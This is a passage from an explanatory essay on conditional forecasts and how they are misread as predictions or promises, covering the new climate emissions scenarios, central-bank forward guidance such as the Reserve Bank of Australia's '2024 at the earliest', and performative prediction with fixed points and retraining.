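| High | Governments roll back policies, and emissions are as high as plausible | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
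| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C, then large-scale carbon removal | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | As little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

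The designers made some of the old misreadings harder to repeat. The scenario names now describe emissions, so readers are less likely to mistake them for temperatures. Every scenario includes some climate policy, so none is a no-policy baseline of the kind that used to be called business as usual. Van Vuuren and colleagues also state that High is not a business-as-usual scenario and that Medium should not be considered the most likely one.

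But the conditions have become more complicated. The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments are carrying out, not pledges without policies behind them. All seven scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to the economy, farming or ecosystems, because other researchers will use them to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. This assumption matters most for the High scenario, which van Vuuren and colleagues judged plausible only on that basis. A world that warms by more than 3°C might be too badly damaged to keep emitting so much.

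### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The new scenarios still come without probabilities, an omission that has been controversial for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the IPCC published a set of 40 emissions scenarios and declined to call any of them more likely than the others. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers needed to know whether the highest warming figures were a serious possibility or a remote one, and that if the experts didn't tell them, they would make their own guesses. He thought the experts' guesses would be better, however subjective. He also showed that treating all the scenarios as equally likely wouldn't solve the problem, because the result depended on which scenarios were included.

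Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probability works differently in the natural sciences. Scientists can use measurements to estimate how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, but nobody can measure how often the 21st century turns out a given way, and people can choose to change its course. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that probabilities would only hide this uncertainty behind spurious expert opinion.

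The new scenarios illustrate Schneider's point about equal weights. Someone who gave all seven the same probability would expect 2.3°C of warming. Three of the seven are low because governments and researchers are interested in the Paris Agreement's goals, not because low emissions are especially likely. Leaving out Low-to-Negative and Very Low would raise the average to 2.6°C without any change in how much warming is likely.

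Van Vuuren and colleagues give a more practical reason for not assigning probabilities to scenarios than Grübler and Nakicenovic did. They think other researchers' probabilistic projections of emissions can be valuable, but these projections depend on choices of method and subjective judgements that scientists don't widely share. They therefore require only that every scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and leave the probabilities to later research.

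The team has roughly ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though without numbers. It calls the old high emissions implausible, which is itself a judgement about probability, and it expects people to consider scenarios at the edges of the range less likely than those in the middle. It also admits that plausibility is subjective. A group trying to agree on inputs for dozens of climate models may not be able to do more. But Schneider was right about what readers would do without numerical probabilities. For fifteen years, many of them treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual". A rough statement that it had perhaps a one-in-twenty chance would have been more accurate, even if nobody could defend the exact figure.

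Even the people who design the scenarios find it hard to discuss them without implying probabilities. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is "now on a trajectory to 2.5-3C of warming", which most listeners would take as a forecast. Yet the Medium scenario, with 2.9°C of warming, assumes that governments will keep their present policies for the rest of the century, which hardly anyone expects. Hausfather warns against treating it as a forecast for that reason. He thinks policies will probably keep getting stronger, though they could also weaken.

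### Two wrong lessons from the retirement of RCP8.5

On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that "its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Several news outlets repeated the claim, and the *Australian* reported that scientists had scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts". On 23 November, after another round of climate talks had failed, Trump wrote that climate science had been "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down by the UN IPCC", according to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026). Yandell (2026) checked that post in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* and concluded that none of this had happened and that Trump was most likely distorting the new scenarios.

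The IPCC assesses other people's research and doesn't develop climate scenarios, so it had none to withdraw. The new scenarios came from a separate project under the World Climate Research Programme. The claim would also be mistaken if the IPCC had designed RCP8.5. The projection concerned P(Y | X), the warming that would follow from a certain emissions path, but the scientists revised their view of P(X), the probability of that path. They would still expect the world to become extremely hot if it emitted that much. Hausfather put the old RCP8.5 emissions through the same simple climate model as the new ones and got 4.9°C of warming in 2100.

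The White House had been more careful a year earlier, in an executive order of May 2025. It said that federal agencies had used RCP8.5 in a misleading way, and cited scientists' warnings against presenting it as a likely outcome. This was a fair criticism of the business-as-usual label. In his later posts, Trump claimed that the projection itself had failed, rather than that people had misused it.

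The retirement of RCP8.5 can also lead people to overstate what climate action has achieved. SSP5-8.5 would have warmed the world by about 4.6°C by 2100, and current policies would warm it by 2.9°C. Climate action has prevented the full 1.7°C difference only if the world would otherwise have followed SSP5-8.5, which was never likely. Hausfather estimates that progress in reducing emissions accounts for around 0.7°C of the difference. The remaining 1°C comes from having started with an extreme baseline instead of a typical one. Even the 0.7°C isn't entirely due to climate policy, since solar panels and batteries might have become cheaper without some of that policy.

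People who celebrate the 1.7°C and people who mock the failed prediction both wrongly assume that scientists expected RCP8.5. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but that the world has since made it implausible. This is consistent with van Vuuren's remark that it was never likely, because a future with a one-in-twenty chance is plausible but unlikely. Removing that chance is real progress, though less than removing a near-certainty.

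The emissions in the old worst case, RCP8.5, are no longer plausible, but warming close to its level still is. At the top of its range, the High scenario reaches 4.4°C in 2100, about the same as the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5. In the Medium scenario, there is around a 3% chance of 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150, if emissions continue.

On 22 September 2026, a *New York Times* opinion article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells also described the new scenarios as "a new round of forecasts from the climate science community". Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected the next day that there were no such forecasts, and accused the two of smuggling RCP8.5 back into the debate. Whether or not the accusation is fair, Pielke was right about the word. Hausfather had explained three weeks earlier why even the medium scenario shouldn't be treated as a forecast, so the article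 probably used the word because newspaper readers know it.

### The energy outlook of 2025

People misread energy scenarios in a similar way. In November 2025 the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, restored the Current Policies Scenario to its annual *World Energy Outlook*, which had omitted it since 2020. This scenario counts only policies already in force, and oil demand in it keeps growing until 2050. The agency's Stated Policies Scenario also counts policies that governments have announced but not yet adopted, and oil demand in it peaks around 2030. The agency says that none of its scenarios is a forecast.

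Reuters reported that oil and gas demand could grow until 2050, and presented this as a departure from the agency's earlier expectation of a faster move to clean energy. The word "could" preserved some of the uncertainty, but the growth came from the revived scenario, while the earlier peak in oil demand came from the Stated Policies Scenario, which still showed a peak. Comparing the two makes a difference in assumptions look like a revised forecast. Journalists made a similar mistake when they compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a later median. Only a comparison of the same scenario in both years would show whether the agency had become more pessimistic about clean energy.

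## Interest-rate guidance and the outlook read as a promise

The couple with the variable-rate mortgage misread forward guidance, a central bank's statement about the likely future course of its interest rate. Central banks use it because the cost of a three-year loan depends largely on where lenders expect the central bank's rate to be over that time. If a central bank convinces lenders that its rate will stay low, the loan becomes cheaper immediately. This is most useful when the rate is already close to zero and the central bank can hardly cut it further.

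The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, published in 2022, distinguishes three forms of guidance. State-based guidance ties the interest rate to economic conditions. In August 2013, for example, the Bank of England said it did not intend to raise its rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Time-based guidance gives a date or a period, as when the Reserve Bank of New Zealand committed in March 2020 to holding its rate at 0.25% for at least a year. Qualitative guidance is vaguer, as in the European Central Bank's 2013 statement that it expected to keep rates at or below their present levels "for an extended period of time".

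State-based guidance copes best with surprises, but it can still go wrong. British unemployment, for example, fell below 7% so quickly that the Bank of England had to change its guidance by May 2014 (Moessner, Jansen and de Haan, 2015, *Communication about future policy rates in theory and practice*).

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve said that it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low at least through late 2014. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* that this could be either a forecast or a promise.

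The Fed might have been making a forecast based on its reaction function, which is what economists call a central bank's usual way of responding to the economy. If it expected the economy to stay weak until late 2014, that function would imply low rates until then, but rates would rise earlier if the economy recovered before then. Campbell and colleagues call this Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi.

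Or the Fed might have been promising to keep rates low until late 2014 even if the economy recovered enough that the Fed would normally raise them. This is called Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't leave his ship when he heard the Sirens. If f is the reaction function and x is the state of the economy, a bank giving Delphic guidance forecasts f(x) for the x it expects, while a bank giving Odyssean guidance commits to a rate below f(x) for a while.

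An Odyssean promise of low interest rates is hard for a central bank to keep. It is meant to make people spend more today because they expect low rates and a boom later. Once the boom arrives, the earlier spending has already happened, and the bank would rather raise rates to control inflation. Only its reputation holds it to the promise. If the public expects the bank to break the promise, people won't spend more today.

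Odyssean guidance can also have conditions. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper and was then president of the Chicago Fed, had proposed that the Fed promise to keep its rate near zero until either unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. That would have been a real promise, but it would not have guaranteed a near-zero rate until any particular date.

Central banks rarely promise to set interest rates at a particular level in the future. Moessner and colleagues found no examples up to 2015 of Odyssean guidance, in which a central bank commits itself to a future policy. *Forward guidance and expectation formation* (Sutherland, 2022) examined eight central banks over 32 years and found that only four had ever made a commitment. However, the wording can be hard to classify. When Campbell and colleagues suggested that the Fed had been making commitments, the economist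 Charles Calomiris reacted with "something of a shock". If economists who study these statements can't agree on whether the Fed made a promise, it seems harsh to blame home buyers for misreading them.

### "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia cut its interest rate, the cash rate, to 0.25% when the pandemic began and to 0.1% in November 2020. The bank changed its guidance several times over the next two years.

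| Date | Condition for raising the rate | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Progress towards full employment, and confidence that inflation will be sustainably within 2–3% | "Some years, but not forever" |
| November 2020 | Actual inflation sustainably within 2–3%, which requires much higher wage growth | Not expected for at least three years |
| February 2021 | Same | Not expected until 2024 at the earliest |
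| July 2021 | Same | Not before 2024 in the bank's central scenario |
| November 2021 | Same | 2024 still possible, but so is an earlier rise |
| April 2022 | Same, with important evidence due soon | No date |
| May 2022 | The board judges that the economy has met the condition | The rate rises by 0.25 points |

From November 2020 the guidance had two parts. The board made a conditional commitment that it *would not* raise the rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3%. It also said that it *did not expect* inflation to meet that condition for at least three years, which was a forecast. Many people combined the commitment with the forecast date and thought the board had said it would not raise the rate until 2024.

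These people reasonably expected low rates until 2024, because the Reserve Bank had told Australians when it expected its condition to be met. Climate modellers, by contrast, leave readers to guess how likely a scenario's condition is. Their mistake was to think that the bank would stick to the date even if inflation returned sooner. Inflation did return sooner, and the bank raised the rate twenty months before the start of 2024. The bank had kept its commitment, but its forecast of when inflation would return had been badly wrong.

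The phrase "at the earliest" added to the misreading, because it sounds like a limit rather than the middle of a range. The bank now acknowledges that its dates covered only its central scenario and worse ones. It didn't publicly discuss what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected.

The share of new home loans at fixed rates peaked at close to 45% in November 2021. Banks had been offering fixed rates well below variable ones, and borrowers who expected rates to rise had even more reason to fix, so this share doesn't measure how many people believed the date in the guidance. Someone who fixed for three years that month would have kept the low rate until late 2024. Borrowers with variable rates, who still took out more than half of new loans, were the most exposed to a rise before that date.

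Later in 2022 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had taken out mortgages because of the guidance. According to SBS's *RBA boss 'sorry' to those who bought homes based on low interest*, Lowe told a Senate committee that "they didn't hear the conditionality, and that was partly our fault".

### Why people remembered the date

Lowe had tried to correct the impression. In February 2021 a journalist asked whether a three- to four-year pledge was too good to be true, and he replied, "I haven't pledged anything." In May his deputy, Guy Debelle, said that policy depended on the state of the economy, not the calendar.

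A date is easier to remember than a condition, and this condition was unusually complicated. Inflation had to be "sustainably" within the target range, which the bank explained in terms of wages. Lowe then said that wage growth would probably have to be above 3%, and many commentators concluded that the bank had a wage target. The date, 2024, needed no explanation, and the bank repeated it for months.

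The bank also had another policy that depended on the date. It aimed to hold down the yield on three-year government bonds, which by 2021 meant keeping the yield on a bond maturing in April 2024 at 0.1%, the same as the cash rate. This made sense only if the cash rate was likely to stay at that level until about then. If the bank had dropped the date from its guidance, investors would have doubted the yield target too. Someone who watched only the bank's actions could reasonably have concluded that it was committed to keeping the cash rate at 0.1% until 2024.

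The bank now thinks a shorter or less specific timeframe would have been better. It also thinks it should have stated a simpler condition, such as inflation between 2 and 3%, without the word "sustainably" or any mention of wages.

### The motive for leaving out the caveats

The board considered describing the uncertainty more fully but decided against it because it feared the caveats might "muddy" its message of support and make the policy less effective.

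The second fear was probably justified. Suppose lenders are certain that the cash rate will stay at 0.1% for three years. If they charge nothing extra for risk, the three-year interest rate will also be about 0.1%. If the bank then says there is a 30% chance of the cash rate being 2% in the third year, the expected rate for that year rises to 0.67%. This raises the three-year average, and with it the three-year interest rate, to about 0.29%, nearly triple what it was before the bank mentioned the risk.

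A central bank in this position therefore has a motive to sound more certain than it is. Stating the condition behind a projection makes a climate scientist's statement only slightly longer, but it can weaken the effect a central bank wants its statement to have. Moessner and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. Unequivocal statements influence markets more than careful ones, but they do more harm to a bank's credibility if the economy changes.

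The board acted in good faith. It believed its forecast, and after predictions of 15% unemployment it wanted to guard against a disaster. The low borrowing costs also helped the economy. But borrowers bore much of the risk that the board had left out, and the bank admits to "considerable reputational damage", which could make its future guidance less effective.

### How markets, forecasters and households read guidance

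Other central banks also gave dates that they had to bring forward. In October 2020 the Bank of Canada projected that it would not meet its condition for raising rates until 2023, but by April 2021 it had moved that date to the second half of 2022. *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Witmer and Jain, 2026), mentions that some observers took the Bank's pandemic commitment as unconditional and did not expect rates to rise when inflation accelerated.

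Traders in financial markets seem to mistake rate guidance for a promise less often. Around February 2021, when the Reserve Bank of Australia adopted the phrase "2024 at the earliest", traders in contracts tied to the cash rate were already starting to price in some chance of an earlier rise. In late 2021 they pushed the yield on the April 2024 bond above the bank's target, and the bank abandoned the target. Mortgage shoppers could have seen the same doubts in fixed loan rates, which by March 2022 were well above variable rates. Yet many people still felt in May that the bank had broken a promise.

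The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden regularly publish forecasts of their own interest rates. Moessner and colleagues cite several studies that suggest markets understand these forecasts are conditional. If traders took a published rate path as a promise, economic news would not change their expectations about rates, but in practice it does. This test can't distinguish traders who read the path as a forecast from traders who read it as a promise and don't believe it, but in either case they don't rely on the path.

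Traders sometimes ignore the path completely. In September 2011 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, published a path on which its rate would rise by about 0.75 percentage points over six quarters. According to Svensson (2015), in *Forward Guidance*, markets expected a fall of about 0.75 points both before and after the announcement, and the Riksbank ended up cutting the rate by a full point. As a deputy governor of the bank, Svensson had consistently voted against its policy, so he had an interest in showing that it was wrong, but the figures don't depend on his opinion.

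Professional forecasters don't treat guidance as a promise either. Sutherland found that after a change in guidance they moved their one-year interest-rate forecasts in the intended direction by only 0.05 percentage points on average. This is surprisingly little, since a change in guidance can imply several moves of 0.25 points. He could not detect any difference between state-based, time-based and qualitative guidance, so there is no sign that professionals respond more strongly to a date. But central banks often mix the three, which may make a difference harder to find.

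Forecasters may read interest-rate guidance as a forecast even when the central bank means it as a promise. Campbell and colleagues looked at days between 1994 and 2007 when Fed statements led markets to expect higher rates. Higher rates normally slow the economy, so forecasters should have predicted more unemployment and less inflation. Instead they predicted less unemployment and more inflation, apparently because they thought the Fed had seen signs of a stronger economy. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (2017), Campbell, Fisher and colleagues later attributed these responses entirely to Delphic guidance, although Sutherland doubts that such effects are very strong. If forecasters do react this way, a promise of low rates could backfire, because they would take it as a sign that the economy will stay weak.

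There is much less evidence about households. The Reserve Bank of Australia cites a 2020 study by Olivier Coibion and colleagues, who found that guidance about interest rates affects households' expectations for longer than guidance about the economy. This is consistent with people remembering the rate and forgetting the reason for it, but it doesn't show that they take the guidance as a promise. The bank describes the Australian public's reaction only in general terms and cites no survey that asked borrowers what they would expect if inflation returned early.

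Experience may explain part of the difference between markets and households. People who follow New Zealand's rate forecasts have seen the central bank revise them substantially and repeatedly, and have learned that they depend on the economy. Australian home buyers, however, heard the same year given for a possible rate rise through most of 2021. Traders also lose money if they rely on an outdated forecast, so they have a strong reason to keep checking whether its conditions still hold.

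### Forecasts based on the market's interest rates

A central bank can avoid forecasting its own interest rate by using the market's forecast instead. The Bank of England has long based its main economic forecast on the assumption that its rate will follow the path implied by market prices. Its inflation forecast is therefore conditional on what investors think the Bank will do, which may not be what the Bank expects to do.

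After large forecasting errors in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, emphasized that the forecast is not necessarily the best guess of the Bank's rate-setting committee, and found several problems with the market path:

- The committee may disagree with it. In February 2026, for instance, MNI (2026) reported that two members wanted to cut rates faster than the market path.
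- The committee's own decision can shift market expectations, which makes the assumption out of date as soon as the Bank publishes it. Finding a path that is still right after publication means looking for a fixed point.
- Market rates include extra compensation for risk, so they are not pure forecasts.
- The Bank averages market prices over several weeks, and usually stops a week before the meeting.
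- Market prices reflect an average of possible rates, while the Bank's forecast is of the most likely outcome.

Specialists learned to work around these problems, and even to use them. If the Bank forecast inflation above its 2% target two or three years ahead, it was hinting that rates would have to be higher than investors expected. A bond trader could understand the hint, but a newspaper reader would probably think the Bank expected to miss its target.

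Besides the market path, the Bank had to assume that the government would do only what it had already announced, which also caused trouble. In February 2021 it projected high unemployment because the government had not yet extended its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who couldn't work, although most people expected it to do so. In August 2022 it projected high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that households would get no more help with energy bills. The long recession it projected that November was largely due to a market path with higher rates than the committee probably expected. Bernanke concluded that these forecasts almost certainly differed from what the committee considered most reasonable.

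Bernanke recommended giving less prominence to the main forecast and publishing alternative scenarios next to it. He wanted explanations strong enough "to penetrate media coverage" when the committee doesn't believe an assumption. He also proposed dropping the Bank's fan charts, graphs of forecast uncertainty that the media rarely showed.

Bernanke did not formally recommend that the Bank of England publish its own rate path, but he saw advantages in it. According to Robinson's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, he dismissed the Bank's old worry that people would take such a path as a promise. Staff at the central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden had told him that this didn't happen there. They also said that markets sometimes disagree with their paths, but that is evidence mostly about traders. The Reserve Bank of Australia's worst problem was with the public,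 so Bernanke may have been too quick to dismiss the worry.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all of Bernanke's recommendations, and it has since made much more use of scenarios. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (February 2026) still had a central projection, but described it as a reasonable baseline for how most of the committee expected the economy to develop if neither of two remaining risks materialised meaningfully. This is more candid than a bare forecast, though it gives readers another condition to remember.

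By April, war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, so the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month set out three scenarios, A, B and C, in place of a single forecast. Committee members soon began to speak in terms of scenarios too. In May, investingLive (2026) reported that Swati Dhingra thought policy was already tight enough to avoid a rate rise under Scenario B. Her statement is hard to mistake for a promise about rates. But B falls between a mild scenario and a severe one, so readers may well take it for the Bank's forecast, as they do with medium population projections.

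The Reserve Bank of Australia has gone back to vaguer, shorter-term guidance. It doesn't plan to publish its own rate path, and if its rate falls close to zero again, it would prefer to base guidance on conditions rather than dates.

The Bank of Canada doesn't publish the rate path behind its projections, although the International Monetary Fund suggested in 2022 and 2023 that it consider doing so. In their May 2026 paper, Witmer and Jain advise caution about publishing it. They think people who follow the bank closely probably understand that a path is conditional, but the general public may not. They also found that the staff's rate forecasts from 2000 to 2019 were little help in predicting rate changes more than one or two quarters ahead, and they note similar findings for other central banks and for markets. The Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance had given a date about three years ahead,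 well beyond that range.

Witmer and Jain suggest several alternatives, including publishing a forecast of the average rate over two years, which would draw less attention to individual moves, and publishing more scenarios. They warn that readers may think a central bank considers a bad scenario more likely than it does, even when the bank states the condition clearly. Readers might also take a scenario as the bank's commitment to act in a certain way if the scenario occurs.

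In April 2022 the Riksbank published a scenario with higher inflation and showed how it might change its rate in response. By June inflation was close to that scenario, but the Riksbank published a different rate path from the one it had shown. Markets hardly reacted, perhaps because it had warned in April that its actual response might differ. Witmer and Jain conclude that emphasizing that a scenario is not a commitment could be enough to keep people from reading it as one, although the Riksbank's experience shows this only for markets.

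## How a published forecast changes its own outcome

A central bank wants people to act on its guidance. If they spend more because of it, inflation may pick up sooner, and the bank may have to raise rates earlier than it forecast. Most other forecasters don't set out to influence anyone, but people can still act on their forecasts and change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this kind of feedback, gives the example of drivers who hear which route is fastest. If enough of them take it, they cause a traffic jam, and another route becomes faster.

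People act on what they think a forecast means, which may not be what the forecaster meant. In an epidemic, misreading one can therefore change how many people fall ill.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined the Last National Bank, which in 1932 is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

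The rumour resembles a conditional forecast with the condition left out. Someone could truthfully have said that the bank would fail if most depositors withdrew their money at once, as nearly any bank would. The depositors heard only that the bank would fail, and they fulfilled the missing condition by rushing to withdraw their money.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false prediction that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He warned that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote, he described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people's reaction to a prediction stops it from coming true. For example, drivers who hear that a route will be the fastest may crowd onto it and slow it down.

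A forecast can also help to fulfil itself without deciding the outcome. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, uses "self-fulfilling" for any public forecast that makes the predicted outcome more likely. This definition suits probabilities better, because a forecast that raises the chance of a bank run from 5% to 20% does a lot of harm even if the run never happens.

### An epidemic that depends on its forecast

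Suppose that an epidemic will cause 10,000 cases if nobody reads a forecast. If the public reads a forecast of p cases, people take precautions in proportion to it, and the number of cases becomes

cases = 10,000 − 0.6p

| Published forecast | Cases that follow | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 too low |
| 4,000 | 7,600 | 3,600 too low |
| 6,250 | 6,250 | None |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 too high |

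A modeller who ignores the public's reaction will forecast 10,000 cases, but only 4,000 people will fall ill. As a plain prediction, 10,000 is badly wrong. But "10,000 if nobody reacts" is still correct, because that many people would have fallen ill without the reaction. A headline writer would probably cut "if nobody reacts", which is the only difference between the two forecasts.

To make a plain prediction that will come true, the modeller has to find a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it. If publishing a forecast of p leads to an outcome of 10,000 − 0.6p, setting p = 10,000 − 0.6p gives p = 6,250.

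The fixed point is accurate, but it leaves out what would happen without precautions. A mayor who reads a forecast of 6,250 cases and later counts 6,250 might conclude that the town's precautions achieved nothing, when they prevented 3,750 cases. To decide whether the precautions are worthwhile, she needs the conditional forecast of 10,000 cases without them.

Publishing the accurate forecast also leads to 2,250 more cases than publishing 10,000. This could tempt a forecaster to exaggerate, and according to the formula, a forecast of about 16,700 would prevent every case. But the formula assumes people keep believing the forecasts, and they probably wouldn't after several had been wrong by thousands. The forecaster can avoid choosing between accuracy and fewer cases by publishing "10,000 if nobody reacts", provided people remember the condition and still take precautions.

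### Alarm, disbelief and fatalism

The 0.6 in the formula depends on how people understand the forecast. The table shows what could happen after a forecast of 10,000 if they reacted differently. All the numbers are invented.

| Reaction | Formula | Cases after a forecast of 10,000 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10,000 − 0.9p | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| Moderate precautions | 10,000 − 0.6p | 4,000 | 6,250 |
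| Disbelief | 10,000 − 0.1p | 9,000 | 9,091 |
| Fatalism | 10,000 + 0.2p | 12,000 | 12,500 |

Suppose a forecast is for 10,000 cases if nobody acts. People who forget the condition may be alarmed because they think 10,000 cases are definitely coming. Others may find the number absurd, because the authorities will obviously do something, and ignore the forecast. The forecast will look accurate if people ignore it and 9,000 cases follow, but badly wrong if alarm leads to action that keeps cases far below 10,000.

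Forecasts can also discourage precautions by making people fatalistic. If people believe that 10,000 will fall ill whatever anyone does, precautions seem pointless, and they may give up even those they would have taken without a forecast. Merton gave the example of a student who is convinced of failing an exam, spends more time worrying than studying, and fails. *Save 2050* (2026), a speculative proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, raises the same concern about pessimistic forecasts and recommends wording them as "if no action is taken, then ...". The advice is sensible, but neither source measures how often forecasts make people fatalistic.

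Overlooking the "if" in a conditional forecast could lead people to take more precautions themselves but give less support to public measures. In a town of 100,000, a forecast of 10,000 cases gives the average resident a 10% risk. A resident who thinks the total is certain can still reduce her own risk by staying at home, so she may take more care than someone who remembers that the forecast is conditional. But she has little reason to support closing the schools, because closing them is meant to reduce a total that she thinks nobody can change.

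Election forecasts can also move voters toward or away from the predicted result. *Price as Focal Point* notes that supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may not bother to vote, and the other candidate's supporters may work harder. Some voters switch to the party that is ahead (the bandwagon effect), and others switch to one that is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. They also note that earlier studies disagree about how strong the two effects are. A pollster who wanted to publish a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after voters react to it, would have to know which effect was stronger.

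### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, disagreed. They showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

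Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof for a forecast of a single number. Let p be a candidate's forecast vote share, from 0 to 1, and R(p) the share the candidate gets after the forecast is published. If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower, so R(p) − p is zero or positive. If the forecast is 1, the result can't be higher, so R(p) − p is zero or negative. If R is continuous, R(p) − p can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so R(p) = p for at least one forecast. For forecasts of several numbers, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

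The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster has to know how people will react to calculate it. A correct forecast also exists only under some conditions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

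Continuity matters because there may be no fixed point if the reaction jumps suddenly. Suppose a government closes schools if the forecast is 5,000 cases or more, and closing them keeps the total to 2,000. If the forecast is lower, schools stay open and there are 10,000 cases. Every plain prediction is then wrong by at least 3,000, however well the forecaster understands the disease and the government.

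Abrupt changes in how people act on a forecast are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then determine whether a patient gets treatment.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that conditional forecasts can remain correct when publishing a forecast changes the outcome. In one of its examples, policymakers introduce social distancing if a forecaster considers many Covid-19 cases more likely than not, and the distancing then prevents those cases. No unconditional forecast can be correct in this situation, but the forecaster can give a correct forecast for each possible decision. If the decision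 is whether to close schools, for instance, the forecaster can say that there will be 10,000 cases if they stay open and 2,000 if they close. Both statements can be correct whatever the government decides.

This works only if the condition covers every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, nobody can guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists without knowing more about how people will react. Suppose the forecast is that 10,000 people will fall ill if the government does nothing. The government leaves schools open, but frightened parents keep their children at home and only 7,000 people fall ill. The forecast was wrong even though its condition held. "If nobody reacts" is therefore a safer condition than "if the government does nothing", though it is harder to imagine and almost never true.

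### Learning from earlier forecasts

Forecasters who don't know how people will react can try to learn from experience. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this process for machine-learning models in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For instance, if a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is retraining, in which developers refit the model to data collected since its release, publish the new version and repeat.

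In the epidemic example, if a similar epidemic returns every year, retraining means using each year's number of cases as the next year's forecast. If the first forecast is 10,000, the next four are 4,000, 7,600, 5,440 and 6,736. Each is 60% as far from the fixed point of 6,250 as the one before, and on the opposite side, so the forecasts approach the fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single fixed point if

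ε < γ/β

Here ε is the model's sensitivity, which limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The loss is the error measure the developers try to minimise. γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model for a given set of data, and β is how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of the loss. In the epidemic example, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.6, so retraining works.

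If the public reacted twice as strongly, so that cases = 10,000 − 1.2p, there would still be a fixed point at about 4,545. But a forecaster who started at 5,000 would then publish 4,000, 5,200, 3,760 and 5,488, moving further from the fixed point each time. With the school closures, the forecasts would alternate between 10,000 and 2,000 forever.

The forecaster may not need to wait for convergence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that when the reaction is linear, its strength can be calculated from three successive forecasts. The forecasts 10,000, 4,000 and 7,600 change by −6,000 and then +3,600, and dividing the second change by the first gives −0.6. Removing the reaction to the first forecast gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 10,000 = 10,000, the number of cases without a forecast. Dividing this by 1 + 0.6 gives the fixed point, 6,250.

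The forecaster thus learns both the conditional forecast and the fixed point, although every forecast was public. The method also works when the reaction is too strong for retraining to converge. But real epidemics seldom stay the same from one round to the next, and Hardt shows that the calculation fails if either the epidemic or people's reaction changes.

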